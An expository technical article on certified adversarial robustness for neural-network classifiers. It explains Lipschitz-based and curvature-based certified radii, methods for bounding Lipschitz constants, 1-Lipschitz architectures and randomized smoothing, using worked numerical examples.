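# Curvature-based and Lipschitz-based robustness certificates for neural networks

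## Certified robustness, Lipschitz constants and curvature

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Changes to the input that are often too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network switch its answer. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues described the effect around 2013 (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Researchers working on certified robustness try to prove, for a particular network and input, that no change below a stated size can switch the answer.

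The usual deterministic proof of robustness uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change as the input changes. A curvature-based proof uses the gradient of the output at the given input and a bound on how fast that gradient can change.

### The margin and the distance to the boundary

For every input x a classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and answers with the class whose logit is largest. Suppose x is a picture of a handwritten 3 and the network gets it right. The logit for "3" then exceeds the logits of the other nine digits. Subtract a rival's logit from the correct class's logit and the result is the margin function against that rival, f(x) = z_correct(x) − z_rival(x), where z stands for a logit. It is positive while the correct class beats the rival and zero where the two tie. There is one such function per rival, so nine of them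 here. (Some papers use the opposite sign. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, subtract the other way round, and their margins are negative at correctly classified inputs.)

A path from x reaches the decision boundary where one of these margins first falls to zero. The distance from x to the nearest such point measures how robust the network is at x, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calls it the minimum adversarial distortion. Distance here means the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The l2 ball of radius r around x contains all inputs within distance r of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, an l2 distance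 of 1.0 is enough to change a single pixel from black to white or to shift a thousand pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness steps.

For a linear classifier, the margin over each rival class falls at a constant rate, so the distance to the boundary with that rival is exactly the margin divided by the slope. The runner-up may not have the nearest boundary. If one rival trails by a margin of 2 with slope 1 and another trails by 3 with slope 3, the first is the runner-up, but its boundary is 2 units away and the other's is only 1. A full certificate therefore has to take the minimum over all rival classes. Singla and Feizi (2020) introduced provable curvature certificates in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, but their experiments use only the runner-up as the rival unless they specify otherwise.

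For a deep network, a large margin alone is almost no guide to the distance from the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph but falls to zero about 0.07 units away. For the same image, a network whose rate of change is limited by design has a certified radius of about 0.24.

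### Certificates, attacks and exact verification

A certificate is a proven lower bound on the distance from an input x to the decision boundary. It is called sound because it may be far smaller than the true distance but never larger. A successful attack gives an upper bound by finding a misclassified input near x. If the certificate is 0.3 and an attack finds a misclassified input at distance 0.9, the true distance is between 0.3 and 0.9. A failed attack does not prove that there is no such input nearby, since a better search may find one, as has happened with many published defences.

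A failed certificate doesn't prove that a network is fragile. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), gives two possible reasons for a "not verified" result. Either the network is fragile at that input, or the method is too loose to show that it is not. A certified radius of zero, or of 0.001, is compatible with both. When one method certifies a larger radius than another on the same network and input, it has proved more of the network's existing robustness without making the network any safer.

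An exact (or "complete") verification method would close the gap, because it decides whether any misclassified point lies within a given radius of an input. Most networks use ReLU as their activation function, the simple nonlinear step between layers. ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For ReLU networks, exact verification is NP-complete, and Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify. In practice, exact tools can still verify some networks. Li and colleagues put the limit, as of 2022, at up to 100,000 neurons for networks trained to ease verification and about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers for others. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, which a solver can enumerate. Networks with smooth activations lack this structure,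 and Entesari and colleagues call exact computation of the distance "effectively intractable" for them.

That is true of networks in general, but individual inputs can be easy. Singla and Feizi's method includes a check that can confirm it has found the closest boundary point, in which case the certificate is exact. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the check succeeded for 44.17% of test images on a two-layer network trained to have low curvature, compared with 2.24% on the same architecture without that training. On a four-layer network trained for low curvature, it succeeded for 19.53%.

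Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius reaches a preset threshold. The definition requires correctness because a certificate concerns only stability. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the certified ball.

### Slope and change of slope

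A walker on a road above a lake illustrates a Lipschitz certificate in one dimension. The walker's height above the water is the margin, and the shoreline is the decision boundary. If the walker is 6 metres above the water and knows only that the road is nowhere steeper than 30 centimetres per metre, they can safely walk 20 metres in either direction, since 20 × 0.3 = 6.

Now suppose the walker knows that the road is level at this spot and that its steepness changes by at most 1 centimetre per metre for each metre walked. After t metres the road can have dropped by at most 0.005t² metres, which reaches 6 metres at about t = 35. This is a curvature certificate, and here it guarantees a longer safe distance than the Lipschitz certificate. If the steepness can change ten times as fast, the curvature certificate's safe distance shrinks to about 11 metres, which is shorter than the Lipschitz one.

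With an image as input, the road becomes a landscape over thousands of coordinates, one per pixel value, and the terms need proper definitions.

The gradient of f at x is the vector of its partial derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length g is the local slope. The Lipschitz constant L of f is the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, L equals the largest gradient length on that domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). So g cannot exceed L, but it can be much smaller. For example, the S-shaped activation function tanh has its steepest slope, 1, at the origin, while its slope at x = 2 is only about 0.07. A certificate at x = 2 that uses only L has to allow for a slope of 1 even close to that point.

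The Hessian of f is the matrix of its second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along coordinate i changes as coordinate j changes. The largest and smallest eigenvalues are the maximum and minimum curvature over all directions at x. A large positive eigenvalue means that f curves sharply upwards along some line through x, and a large negative one means that it curves sharply downwards. The curvature constant K is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the smallest number for which ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. Where second derivatives exist, this is equivalent to bounding the absolute value of every Hessian eigenvalue by K at every input. A ReLU network generally has no finite K because the slope of ReLU jumps at zero.

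In symbols, the two safe distances are f/L and (√(g² + 2Kf) − g)/K, each minimised over the rival classes.

Nobody knows the exact L or K of a trained deep network, so programs compute upper bounds on them. An overestimate makes the certified radius smaller but still valid, while an underestimate makes it larger and possibly invalid. Brau and colleagues warn that the standard iterative routine for computing how much a layer can stretch its input converges from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. They also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of a published Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, even though attacks found more adversarial examples inside that radius than a sound certificate could allow.

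Work on Lipschitz-based robustness is older than work on curvature. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constants of networks layer by layer when they reported adversarial examples. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave what they describe as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. They objected to using one constant for the whole input space because, they argued, an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between classes. A global constant reflects only the sharp transitions and gives a poor bound everywhere else. They instead bounded the constant within a ball around the input, and their bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

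Curvature partly addresses the same complaint, because the slope g is specific to each input even when K is global. Earlier researchers had trained networks using estimates of curvature, which worked well against known attacks but did not prove robustness. In 2020, Singla and Feizi introduced a certificate that proves robustness by solving a convex optimisation problem for each input. In 2024, Entesari and colleagues published the closed formula above, in a version that also covers other norms. How much curvature helps in practice depends on how small a K anyone can prove. Li and colleagues write that for networks with no special training, both Lipschitz and curvature methods usually certify next to nothing.

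### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

Both certificates are deterministic, so the radius is certain to be valid if the computed bound on L or K is valid. Randomized smoothing, the main alternative for l2 distances, replaces the network with a classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. If that class's share of the copies is large enough, no small shift of the input can change the result. In the form that Cohen and colleagues use in practice, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning share (it must exceed one half), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.

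Nobody can compute the true share p for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples, and an unlucky sample yields a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues held that risk to at most 0.1% per input, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. One certificate took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. By comparison, a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs one ordinary evaluation per certificate, and the curvature formula also needs the gradients of the margins.

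Smoothing requires no assumptions about the network inside the vote. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet, with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Hu and colleagues brought deterministic Lipschitz certificates to ImageNet in 2023. Smoothing's guarantee covers only the vote, and the underlying network may remain as fragile as before.

The two families are mathematically related. After a change of scale, the true vote share is a Lipschitz function of the input with constant 1/σ, and Brau and colleagues recover the smoothing radius from this fact. Singla and Feizi prove that smoothing also bounds curvature. Chance enters only when a program has to estimate the share by sampling. Because of this sampling, Singla and Feizi caution that their certified accuracies are not directly comparable with the smoothing accuracies they report alongside them.

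## How a Lipschitz bound yields a certified radius

Take a correctly classified input x and one rival class, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin function f against that rival. Pick any point x′ where the two classes tie, so that f(x′) = 0. For this pair of points the Lipschitz condition is |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Because f(x′) is zero and f(x) is positive, the left side is simply f(x). Dividing both sides by L gives

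‖x − x′‖ ≥ f(x)/L.

The argument holds for every tie point x′, so every tie point is at least f(x)/L away from x. The smallest f(x)/L over the rival classes is therefore a certified radius, called the Lipschitz radius.

Any finite upper bound on L can be used in place of L. Standard fully connected and convolutional networks always have one, but standard transformers don't, because their attention layers multiply the input by itself, which lets the slope grow without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

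### The square root of two and the last layer

Researchers often bound the whole vector of logits instead of the separate margins. Suppose that vector is 1-Lipschitz, so moving the input by a distance of 1 moves the vector by at most 1. The gap between two logits closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the vector moves by 1, each of the two logits then changes by 1/√2, because (1/√2)² + (1/√2)² = 1, and the gap closes by √2. The margin therefore has Lipschitz constant at most √2, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. If the vector's constant is L instead of 1, the divisor is √2·L.

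With the same divisor for every rival, the runner-up always sets the radius. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l_2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, bound each pair of classes separately instead. Let h be everything in the network before the last linear layer, and suppose h is 1-Lipschitz. The logit of class i is w_i·h(x) + b_i, where w_i is row i of the last weight matrix. The margin of class l over class i is then (w_l − w_i)·h(x) plus a constant, and its Lipschitz constant is at most ‖w_l − w_i‖. The certified radius becomes

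min over i ≠ l of (z_l(x) − z_i(x)) / ‖w_l − w_i‖.

For a given network, dividing the margin by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows is never worse than dividing by √2 times the norm of the last matrix. If two rows have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, their difference has length 1, so a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.5. Dividing by √2 would give 0.35. The divisor varies between rival classes and can exceed √2, reaching 2 for unit rows that point in opposite directions, so the rival that sets the radius need not be the runner-up.

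Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks kept the rows of the last layer at length 1 and perpendicular to one another. Singla and colleagues object that a row of fixed length can raise its logit only by turning, and the other rows must then turn with it to stay perpendicular. Learning about one class therefore disturbs the rest, and the problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. When they dropped the constraint entirely, the rows often grew long and the certificates shrank. Lengthening every row by the same factor would not change the radius, because the margins and their divisors would scale equally. The harm therefore probably comes from training, where longer rows reduce the loss without moving the decision boundary further from the data.

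Their remedy, last-layer normalisation, divides each row by its length before computing the logits, so the rows still have length 1 but can point in any direction. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, this raised one network's certified accuracy by 4.71 percentage points at radius 36/255, or about 0.14.

### Bounding the constant of a trained network

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*. Upper bounds are available, but the more accurate ones take longer to compute. A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs is enough to compare them. Its first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. After the ReLU, the second layer halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The doubling and halving cancel, so the network just applies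 ReLU to its input, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch distances by at most L₁L₂. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU has constant 1, so it doesn't change the product. In the tiny network, both linear layers have spectral norm 2, so the bound is 4.

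The gap arises because the two layers stretch different directions. The product would be exact only if the vector that the first layer stretches most came out pointing in the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through the network. Each additional layer can widen the gap. Ten copies of the tiny network in a row still have a true constant of 1, but the product of their twenty norms is over a million.

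A loose Lipschitz constant for the activation function has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues correct a published value of 1 for the sigmoid, whose true constant is 1/4. The larger value is still a valid upper bound, but it multiplies the product by an unnecessary factor of four for each sigmoid layer.

The product bound needs only the weight matrices, so one calculation covers every input. Power iteration, the usual way to compute each matrix's spectral norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector's direction settles. It approaches the norm from below, so Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration as a safer alternative, which works on the matrix itself and approaches the norm from above.

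A bound called LipLT recovers some of the lost cancellation. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives it with a loop transformation, which splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU the split is v/2 + |v|/2. The linear parts let neighbouring weight matrices multiply together before the program takes a norm, so opposing stretches can cancel. The remainder |v|/2 has Lipschitz constant 1/2, and the program bounds it with the ordinary product. For one hidden layer with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ the result is

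½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

In the tiny network, W₂W₁ is the identity, which has norm 1, so LipLT gives ½ + 2 = 2.5. For a deeper network, LipLT repeats this step at each layer in turn, using the constants already found for the earlier layers. For ReLU networks the bound never exceeds the plain product, because the norm of a product of matrices never exceeds the product of their norms. LipLT again needs only the weight matrices as input, but the number of norms to compute grows with the square of the depth, whereas the plain product needs one per layer.

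LipSDP is more accurate and far more expensive. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that an activation function has a limited range of slopes, [α, β], which is [0, 1] for ReLU. If a neuron's input changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δu between αΔv and βΔv. An equivalent statement is

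(Δu − αΔv)(Δu − βΔv) ≤ 0.

There is one such inequality per neuron. LipSDP scales each inequality by a nonnegative multiplier, adds the results, and searches for the multipliers that give the smallest provable γ in ‖Δoutput‖² ≤ γ‖Δinput‖². The proof succeeds if one large matrix, built from the weights and the multipliers, has no negative eigenvalues. This search is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle. The resulting bound on L is √γ.

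In the tiny network, multipliers of 1/4 and 4 for the two neurons prove γ = 1, so LipSDP finds the true constant. A variant called LipSDP-Layer needs less computation because it uses a single multiplier for all the neurons in a layer. The best shared multiplier for this network is 8/17, which raises the bound to about 2.1.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative bound available with a polynomial-time guarantee, but one that scales very poorly to the deep and wide networks used in practice. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, write that the computation it requires grows exponentially with depth. The growth is better described as polynomial, because the matrix size grows linearly with the number of neurons and solvers take polynomial time in that size. LipSDP is still too slow for most image classifiers.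 In the standard formulation, a CIFAR-10 image contributes 3,072 rows to the matrix before any hidden neurons are counted.

Most of the matrix is zero because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. Xue and colleagues use this to split the large condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which saves time, especially in deeper networks, without losing accuracy. Xu and Sivaranjani's earlier ECLipsE method solves one small problem per layer, so its running time grows linearly with depth. It fixes each layer's multipliers before moving to the next, so its bound can be looser than one found by searching over all the multipliers jointly.

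### Bounds that hold near one input

All of these bounds are global. A local bound, like those of Hein and Andriushchenko, holds only in a ball around the input being certified. If L_r bounds the Lipschitz constant within distance r of x, the certified radius is the smaller of r and f/L_r, because the bound doesn't apply outside the ball. A larger ball allows a larger certified radius, but it may also include steeper parts of the function, which would increase L_r.

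*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tightens the product bound by removing neurons whose output is constant inside the ball. The method first computes lower and upper limits on each neuron's input over the ball. If the upper limit for a ReLU neuron is at or below zero, its output is zero throughout the ball. The method deletes that neuron's row from the preceding weight matrix and its column from the following one, then multiplies the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting rows and columns can't increase a spectral norm, so the local bound never exceeds the global product.

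In the tiny network, the second hidden neuron stays at zero throughout the ball of radius 0.5 around the input (1, −1). Removing it leaves two layers with norms 2 and 1/2, which lowers the bound from 4 to the correct value of 1. Around (1, 1) both neurons stay active, so neither can be removed and the bound remains 4.

The method helps much more when training uses it too. On a CIFAR-10 network already trained with another method, it raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the local bound from the start gave 54.3%. Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU at a learned threshold, so neurons can become constant at the top of their range as well as at zero. They also add a penalty that favours constant neurons. In the resulting networks, the program could remove more than 45% of the rows and columns.

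The calculation requires a separate power iteration for every layer and every input, which took 137 steps on average in one layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Only 13.8% of the test images needed it, because the global bound had already certified 51.0% and another 35.2% were either misclassified or broken by an attack. Using fewer steps during training can sharply reduce certified accuracy. With two steps from a random starting vector, it fell to 0.5%, while two steps from a vector saved in the previous round gave the full 54.3%.

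ECLipsE-Gen-Local applies the local idea to LipSDP. It takes the weights, the biases, the activation function and the ball as input. The biases, which the global bounds don't need, help determine which part of each activation function is in use. At each layer, the program bounds the range of each neuron's input over the ball and narrows the neuron's slope range accordingly. For tanh, the global slope range is [0, 1], but a neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2 has slopes between about 0.07 and 0.42. The program then solves a small semidefinite problem for the layer, or uses a faster but somewhat looser closed-form formula, before moving to the next layer.

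Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing the slope ranges never loosens the best bound obtainable from the full semidefinite program. The ranges must be correct, however, and the paper's printed formula for tanh is wrong when the interval contains zero. It uses the slope at the endpoint nearer to zero as the upper slope, which is too small because tanh is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1.

For the tiny network around (1, 1), the program would detect that both ReLUs have slope exactly 1 throughout the ball. It could then merge the two layers into one linear map and obtain the correct constant of 1, where the method of Huang and colleagues gives 4. The total computation again grows linearly with depth, but it must be repeated for every input. In experiments on small balls, the bounds came close to the norm of the network's derivative at the centre, which is a lower limit on any valid bound.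 One of the main sets of tests used random networks with 5 inputs, 2 outputs and at most 25 layers of 60 neurons, which are very different from an image classifier.

### Building the bound into the network

A designer can fix a network's Lipschitz bound in advance by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, instead of estimating the constant after training. The product bound is then 1 at any depth and for any values the weights take during training. Certifying an input requires one ordinary evaluation of the network. The certified radius is the difference between the two largest logits, divided by √2.

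The natural choice for a linear layer is an orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I and so preserves the length of every vector. It stretches all directions equally, so orthogonal layers cannot have the misalignment that makes the product bound loose in ordinary networks.

The oldest way to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal during training is to penalize the difference between WᵀW and the identity, but this leaves the matrix only approximately orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant isn't guaranteed. Most newer methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the weights from it with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, and its exponential is a rotation by that angle. For fully connected layers, the program can store the finished matrix after training, so the constraint adds no computation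 when the network is used.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because an orthogonal filter doesn't guarantee an orthogonal convolution. One solution uses a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, then makes each of those matrices orthogonal. This adds a forward and an inverse transform to every layer, during both training and inference. Another approximates the exponential of the convolution with a truncated series, which takes more computation as the number of terms grows. A third, used by LipNeXt, changes the optimiser so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

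SLL layers (the letters stand for "SDP-based Lipschitz layer") reach a constant of 1 by a different route. They are residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Adding up the constants of the two parts would give a total above 1, but that ignores the way they offset each other. Brau and colleagues give the formula as

x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b),

where σ is ReLU, b is a bias and D is a diagonal matrix. Each entry of D is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. With a single input and a single neuron, D equals θ², and the slope of the layer is 1 − 2σ′, where σ′ is the slope of the activation. Since σ′ lies between 0 and 1, the slope of the layer lies between −1 and 1. In higher dimensions the row sums make D large enough for the same argument to go through. The proof uses only the slope range of σ, so it also covers smooth activations with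 slopes between 0 and 1.

### Shrinking gradients and sorting activations

A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is easy to certify but can be hard to train. Training adjusts the early layers using a gradient that passes backwards through all the later ones, and each 1-Lipschitz layer may shorten that gradient but cannot lengthen it. Singla and colleagues credit Anil and colleagues with identifying this problem in 2018. ReLU causes much of the shrinkage, because a neuron that outputs zero passes no gradient back. If the gradient's components are equal in size and ReLU zeroes half of them at each layer, the gradient keeps 71% of its length after one layer and about 3% after ten.

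In an unconstrained network, larger weights can make up for this shrinkage, but the Lipschitz constraint rules them out here. The gradient of the margin with respect to the input shrinks in the same way, so the margin rises more slowly with distance from the boundary than a Lipschitz constant of √2 would permit, and the certified radii are smaller as a result.

Anil and colleagues preserved the gradient's length at every layer by combining orthogonal matrices with an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group in descending order. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and turns (3, 5) into (5, 3). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's length. GroupSort is still nonlinear, because how it rearranges the values depends on the input. Singla and colleagues generalise MaxMin to the Householder activation, which leaves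 vectors on one side of a plane unchanged and reflects those on the other side across it. The network can learn where to put the plane.

The absolute value function has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Brau and colleagues report that a norm-constrained stack of ReLU layers cannot represent it while preserving the gradient's length. MaxMin can, because |x| is the larger of x and −x. A single SLL neuron with θ = −1 and b = 0 can too, because its formula becomes x + 2·ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Brau and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region.

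A 1-Lipschitz network still needs large margins, and training with the standard cross-entropy loss doesn't produce them. Once that loss is small, its gradient shrinks, even if the margin could still grow. Singla and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the certified radius from the loss. They do this only for correctly classified inputs, because including misclassified ones penalised mistakes too heavily and left the remaining radii small.

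GloRo, another training method, adds an artificial class whose logit is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius to be certified. The correct class scores higher than the artificial one exactly when the certified radius reaches ε, so ordinary training with the extra class also trains the network to be certifiable at that radius. With L fixed in advance, the network can't widen its margins just by scaling up its outputs.

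### Flat regions around the input

The Lipschitz radius underestimates the true distance to the boundary unless the margin falls at the maximum rate L all the way there. Suppose the margin along a line is tanh(x), with the boundary at x = 0 and L = 1. At x = 2 the margin is 0.96, so the certificate is 0.96, while the true distance is 2. At x = 5 the margin and the certificate are both just under 1, while the true distance is 5. No input on this line has a certificate above 1, however far it is from the boundary.

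A local bound recovers part of the lost radius. At x = 5, the best ball gives a certified radius of about 3.7. Finding that ball requires trying several sizes and computing a new bound on L for each. A ball large enough to reach the decision boundary would include the steepest point of the curve, which would bring the certified radius back down to 1.

The certified radius f/L is less conservative for networks that preserve gradient length, because they have fewer flat regions. In an ideal network of this kind, the slope of the margin equals its bound almost everywhere. The radius is most conservative for networks whose outputs level off away from the boundary, as tanh does. At x = 5 the slope of tanh is about 0.0002. One gradient calculation would give this slope, but f/L does not use it.

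## How a curvature bound yields a certified radius

A certificate that uses the slope at the input also needs a limit on how quickly that slope can change. Suppose a program has computed such a limit, the curvature constant K, from the network's weights. Let x be a correctly classified input, f its margin function against one rival class, and g the slope of f at x.

Move away from x in a straight line. At the start, the margin falls by at most g per unit of distance, because the gradient's length is the steepest slope in any direction. After a distance s the gradient has changed by at most Ks, so the margin there falls by at most g + Ks per unit of distance. Adding up these rates from s = 0 to s = r gives a total fall of at most gr + Kr²/2. For every point x′ at distance r from x, therefore,

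f(x′) ≥ f(x) − gr − Kr²/2.

The right side is a parabola in r that starts at f(x) and bends downwards. The rival can't catch up before the parabola reaches zero, which happens when Kr²/2 + gr = f(x). This quadratic equation has one positive solution,

r = (√(g² + 2Kf) − g)/K,

and the smallest such r over the rival classes is the curvature radius.

The walker above the lake had a safe distance of about 35 metres on level ground. If the road already falls by 10 centimetres per metre where the walker stands, the same formula gives 26 metres.

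Entesari and colleagues derive the inequality from the same sum, written as an integral, and state the formula for every lp norm. The slope must then be measured in the dual of that norm. For example, if an attacker may change every pixel by up to r, g becomes the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives, and K must change to match.

The derivation compares the gradient along the path only with the gradient at x. A program can therefore use a smaller constant that bounds how much the gradient differs from its value at x. Entesari and colleagues call this an anchored constant.

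Four years earlier, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) proved a bound that leads to the same formula in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*. They consider a ball of radius R around the input, where K_R is the largest curvature inside the ball. They show that the distance to the boundary is at least the smaller of R and f/(g + RK_R/2), where R is chosen to make this bound as large as possible. If the same K is used for every ball, the best R makes the two quantities equal, which gives the quadratic above.

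Using a curvature bound K_R specific to the ball, instead of the global bound K, can give a larger certified radius. For the margin tanh(x) at x = 5, where the boundary is 5 units away, the global K of about 0.77 certifies a radius of 1.6, while the best choice of ball certifies about 3.2. Mustafa and colleagues based a training penalty on their bound. To reduce computation, they replaced K_R with the curvature at the training input, which does not bound the curvature elsewhere in the ball.

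### The formula at its two extremes

Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by √(g² + 2Kf) + g gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

r = 2f / (g + √(g² + 2Kf)).

As K goes to zero, the radius approaches f/g, the exact distance to the boundary for a linear classifier. As g goes to zero, it approaches √(2f/K), the safe distance where the gradient is zero. Each limit is also an upper bound on the radius, because increasing g or K increases the denominator. When the gradient is large, even a perfect curvature bound can't certify a radius greater than f/g.

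With f = 1 and g = 1, the radius is 1 for K = 0, 0.73 for K = 1 and 0.13 for K = 100. For large K, the radius shrinks only roughly as 1/√K. Overestimating K a hundredfold therefore shrinks the radius by at most a factor of ten, whereas overestimating L a hundredfold divides the Lipschitz radius f/L by a hundred. This matters because computed curvature bounds for deep networks can be very loose.

Doubling all the logits doubles f, g and K but leaves the radius unchanged, as it should, since the decision boundary hasn't moved. The second form is also safer to program, because when K is tiny, the first form subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides the result by a tiny number, which magnifies rounding errors.

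### Why the slope has to stay in the formula

The formula √(2f/K) needs only the margin and K, but it is not safe to use for every input. It ignores the slope, so the radius it gives is never smaller than the correct one and can be too large. The walker on the road that falls by 10 centimetres per metre would trust a distance of 35 metres when the water could be only 26 metres away.

The slope term gr can't be left out, even when K is small. A short step of length r straight down the gradient lowers the margin by about gr. As r gets smaller, Kr²/2 shrinks much faster than gr, so for short enough steps the slope accounts for nearly all of the fall, whatever K is.

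Opazo (2026) says in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that Walter and colleagues made this mistake in a certificate published in 2026. Their certificate limits how much a change in the input can raise the loss, the quantity that training minimises. It uses the curvature of the loss and omits the gradient, on the grounds that training ends at a minimum. But at a minimum, only the average gradient over the training set has to be zero, and the gradients of individual examples can still be large.

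Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1. Two are labelled class 1 and one is labelled class 0, so the best model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. The three examples' gradients then sum to zero, but none of them is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the maximum increase given by the published expression. For a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the expression certifies a radius of 0.0299, yet this move of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

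The omitted term is also large in trained networks. Opazo used 2,048 test images to study five convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and changed each image's features (the values that enter the last layer) in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the change was one thousandth of the features' length, the omitted slope term was a median of 10.6 times the curvature term. The actual rise in loss exceeded the curvature term for every combination of network and image.

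The repair restores the slope and gives the closed formula again, with the loss tolerance in place of f and D²/4 in place of K, where D is the largest distance between any two rows of the last weight matrix. D²/4 bounds the curvature of the standard cross-entropy loss with respect to the features. In any direction, that curvature is the variance of a quantity whose range is at most D, and a variance can't exceed a quarter of the squared range. The resulting radius applies to the features, and dividing it by a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers gives a radius for the input.

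The repaired bound held in all 71,680 of Opazo's measurements. When the features changed by one hundred-thousandth of their length, the bound was typically 4% above the actual rise in loss. When they changed by one hundredth, it was 38 times too high, because it is calculated as if the curvature stayed at its worst possible value along the whole path. A margin certificate that uses a single curvature bound K for the whole input space has the same weakness.

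### Searching for the nearest tie

The parabola describes a worst case in which the margin falls along its steepest slope and keeps curving downwards at the maximum rate. Few real margins do this. Singla and Feizi's curvature-based robustness certificate (CRC) uses the true margin function, and uses K only to ensure that a numerical solver can find the right answer.

The derivation starts by looking for the tie point closest to x, meaning the point x′ with f(x′) = 0 that minimises ½‖x′ − x‖². This objective has the same minimiser as the distance and simpler derivatives. The tie points can form a surface of almost any shape, however. A solver that moves along this surface may stop at a point that is closer to x than its neighbours but not the closest overall, in which case the distance to that point is not a valid certificate.

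Lagrangian duality avoids this by replacing the requirement f(x′) = 0 with a penalty. For a fixed number η ≥ 0, called the multiplier, define

d(η) = the minimum over all x′ of ½‖x′ − x‖² + ηf(x′).

The penalty is zero at tie points because f is zero there, so the objective at the nearest tie point is half the squared distance to the boundary. The minimum over all points, d(η), can't exceed that value. Every η therefore gives a certified radius of √(2d(η)), provided d(η) is positive and the solver has found the true minimum.

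The curvature bound makes the second condition achievable. The Hessian of ½‖x′ − x‖² is the identity matrix, so each eigenvalue λ of the margin's Hessian gives an eigenvalue 1 + ηλ of the whole expression's Hessian. If every λ lies between −K and K and η is at most 1/K, none of these eigenvalues is negative, so the expression is convex and any local minimum is also a global one.

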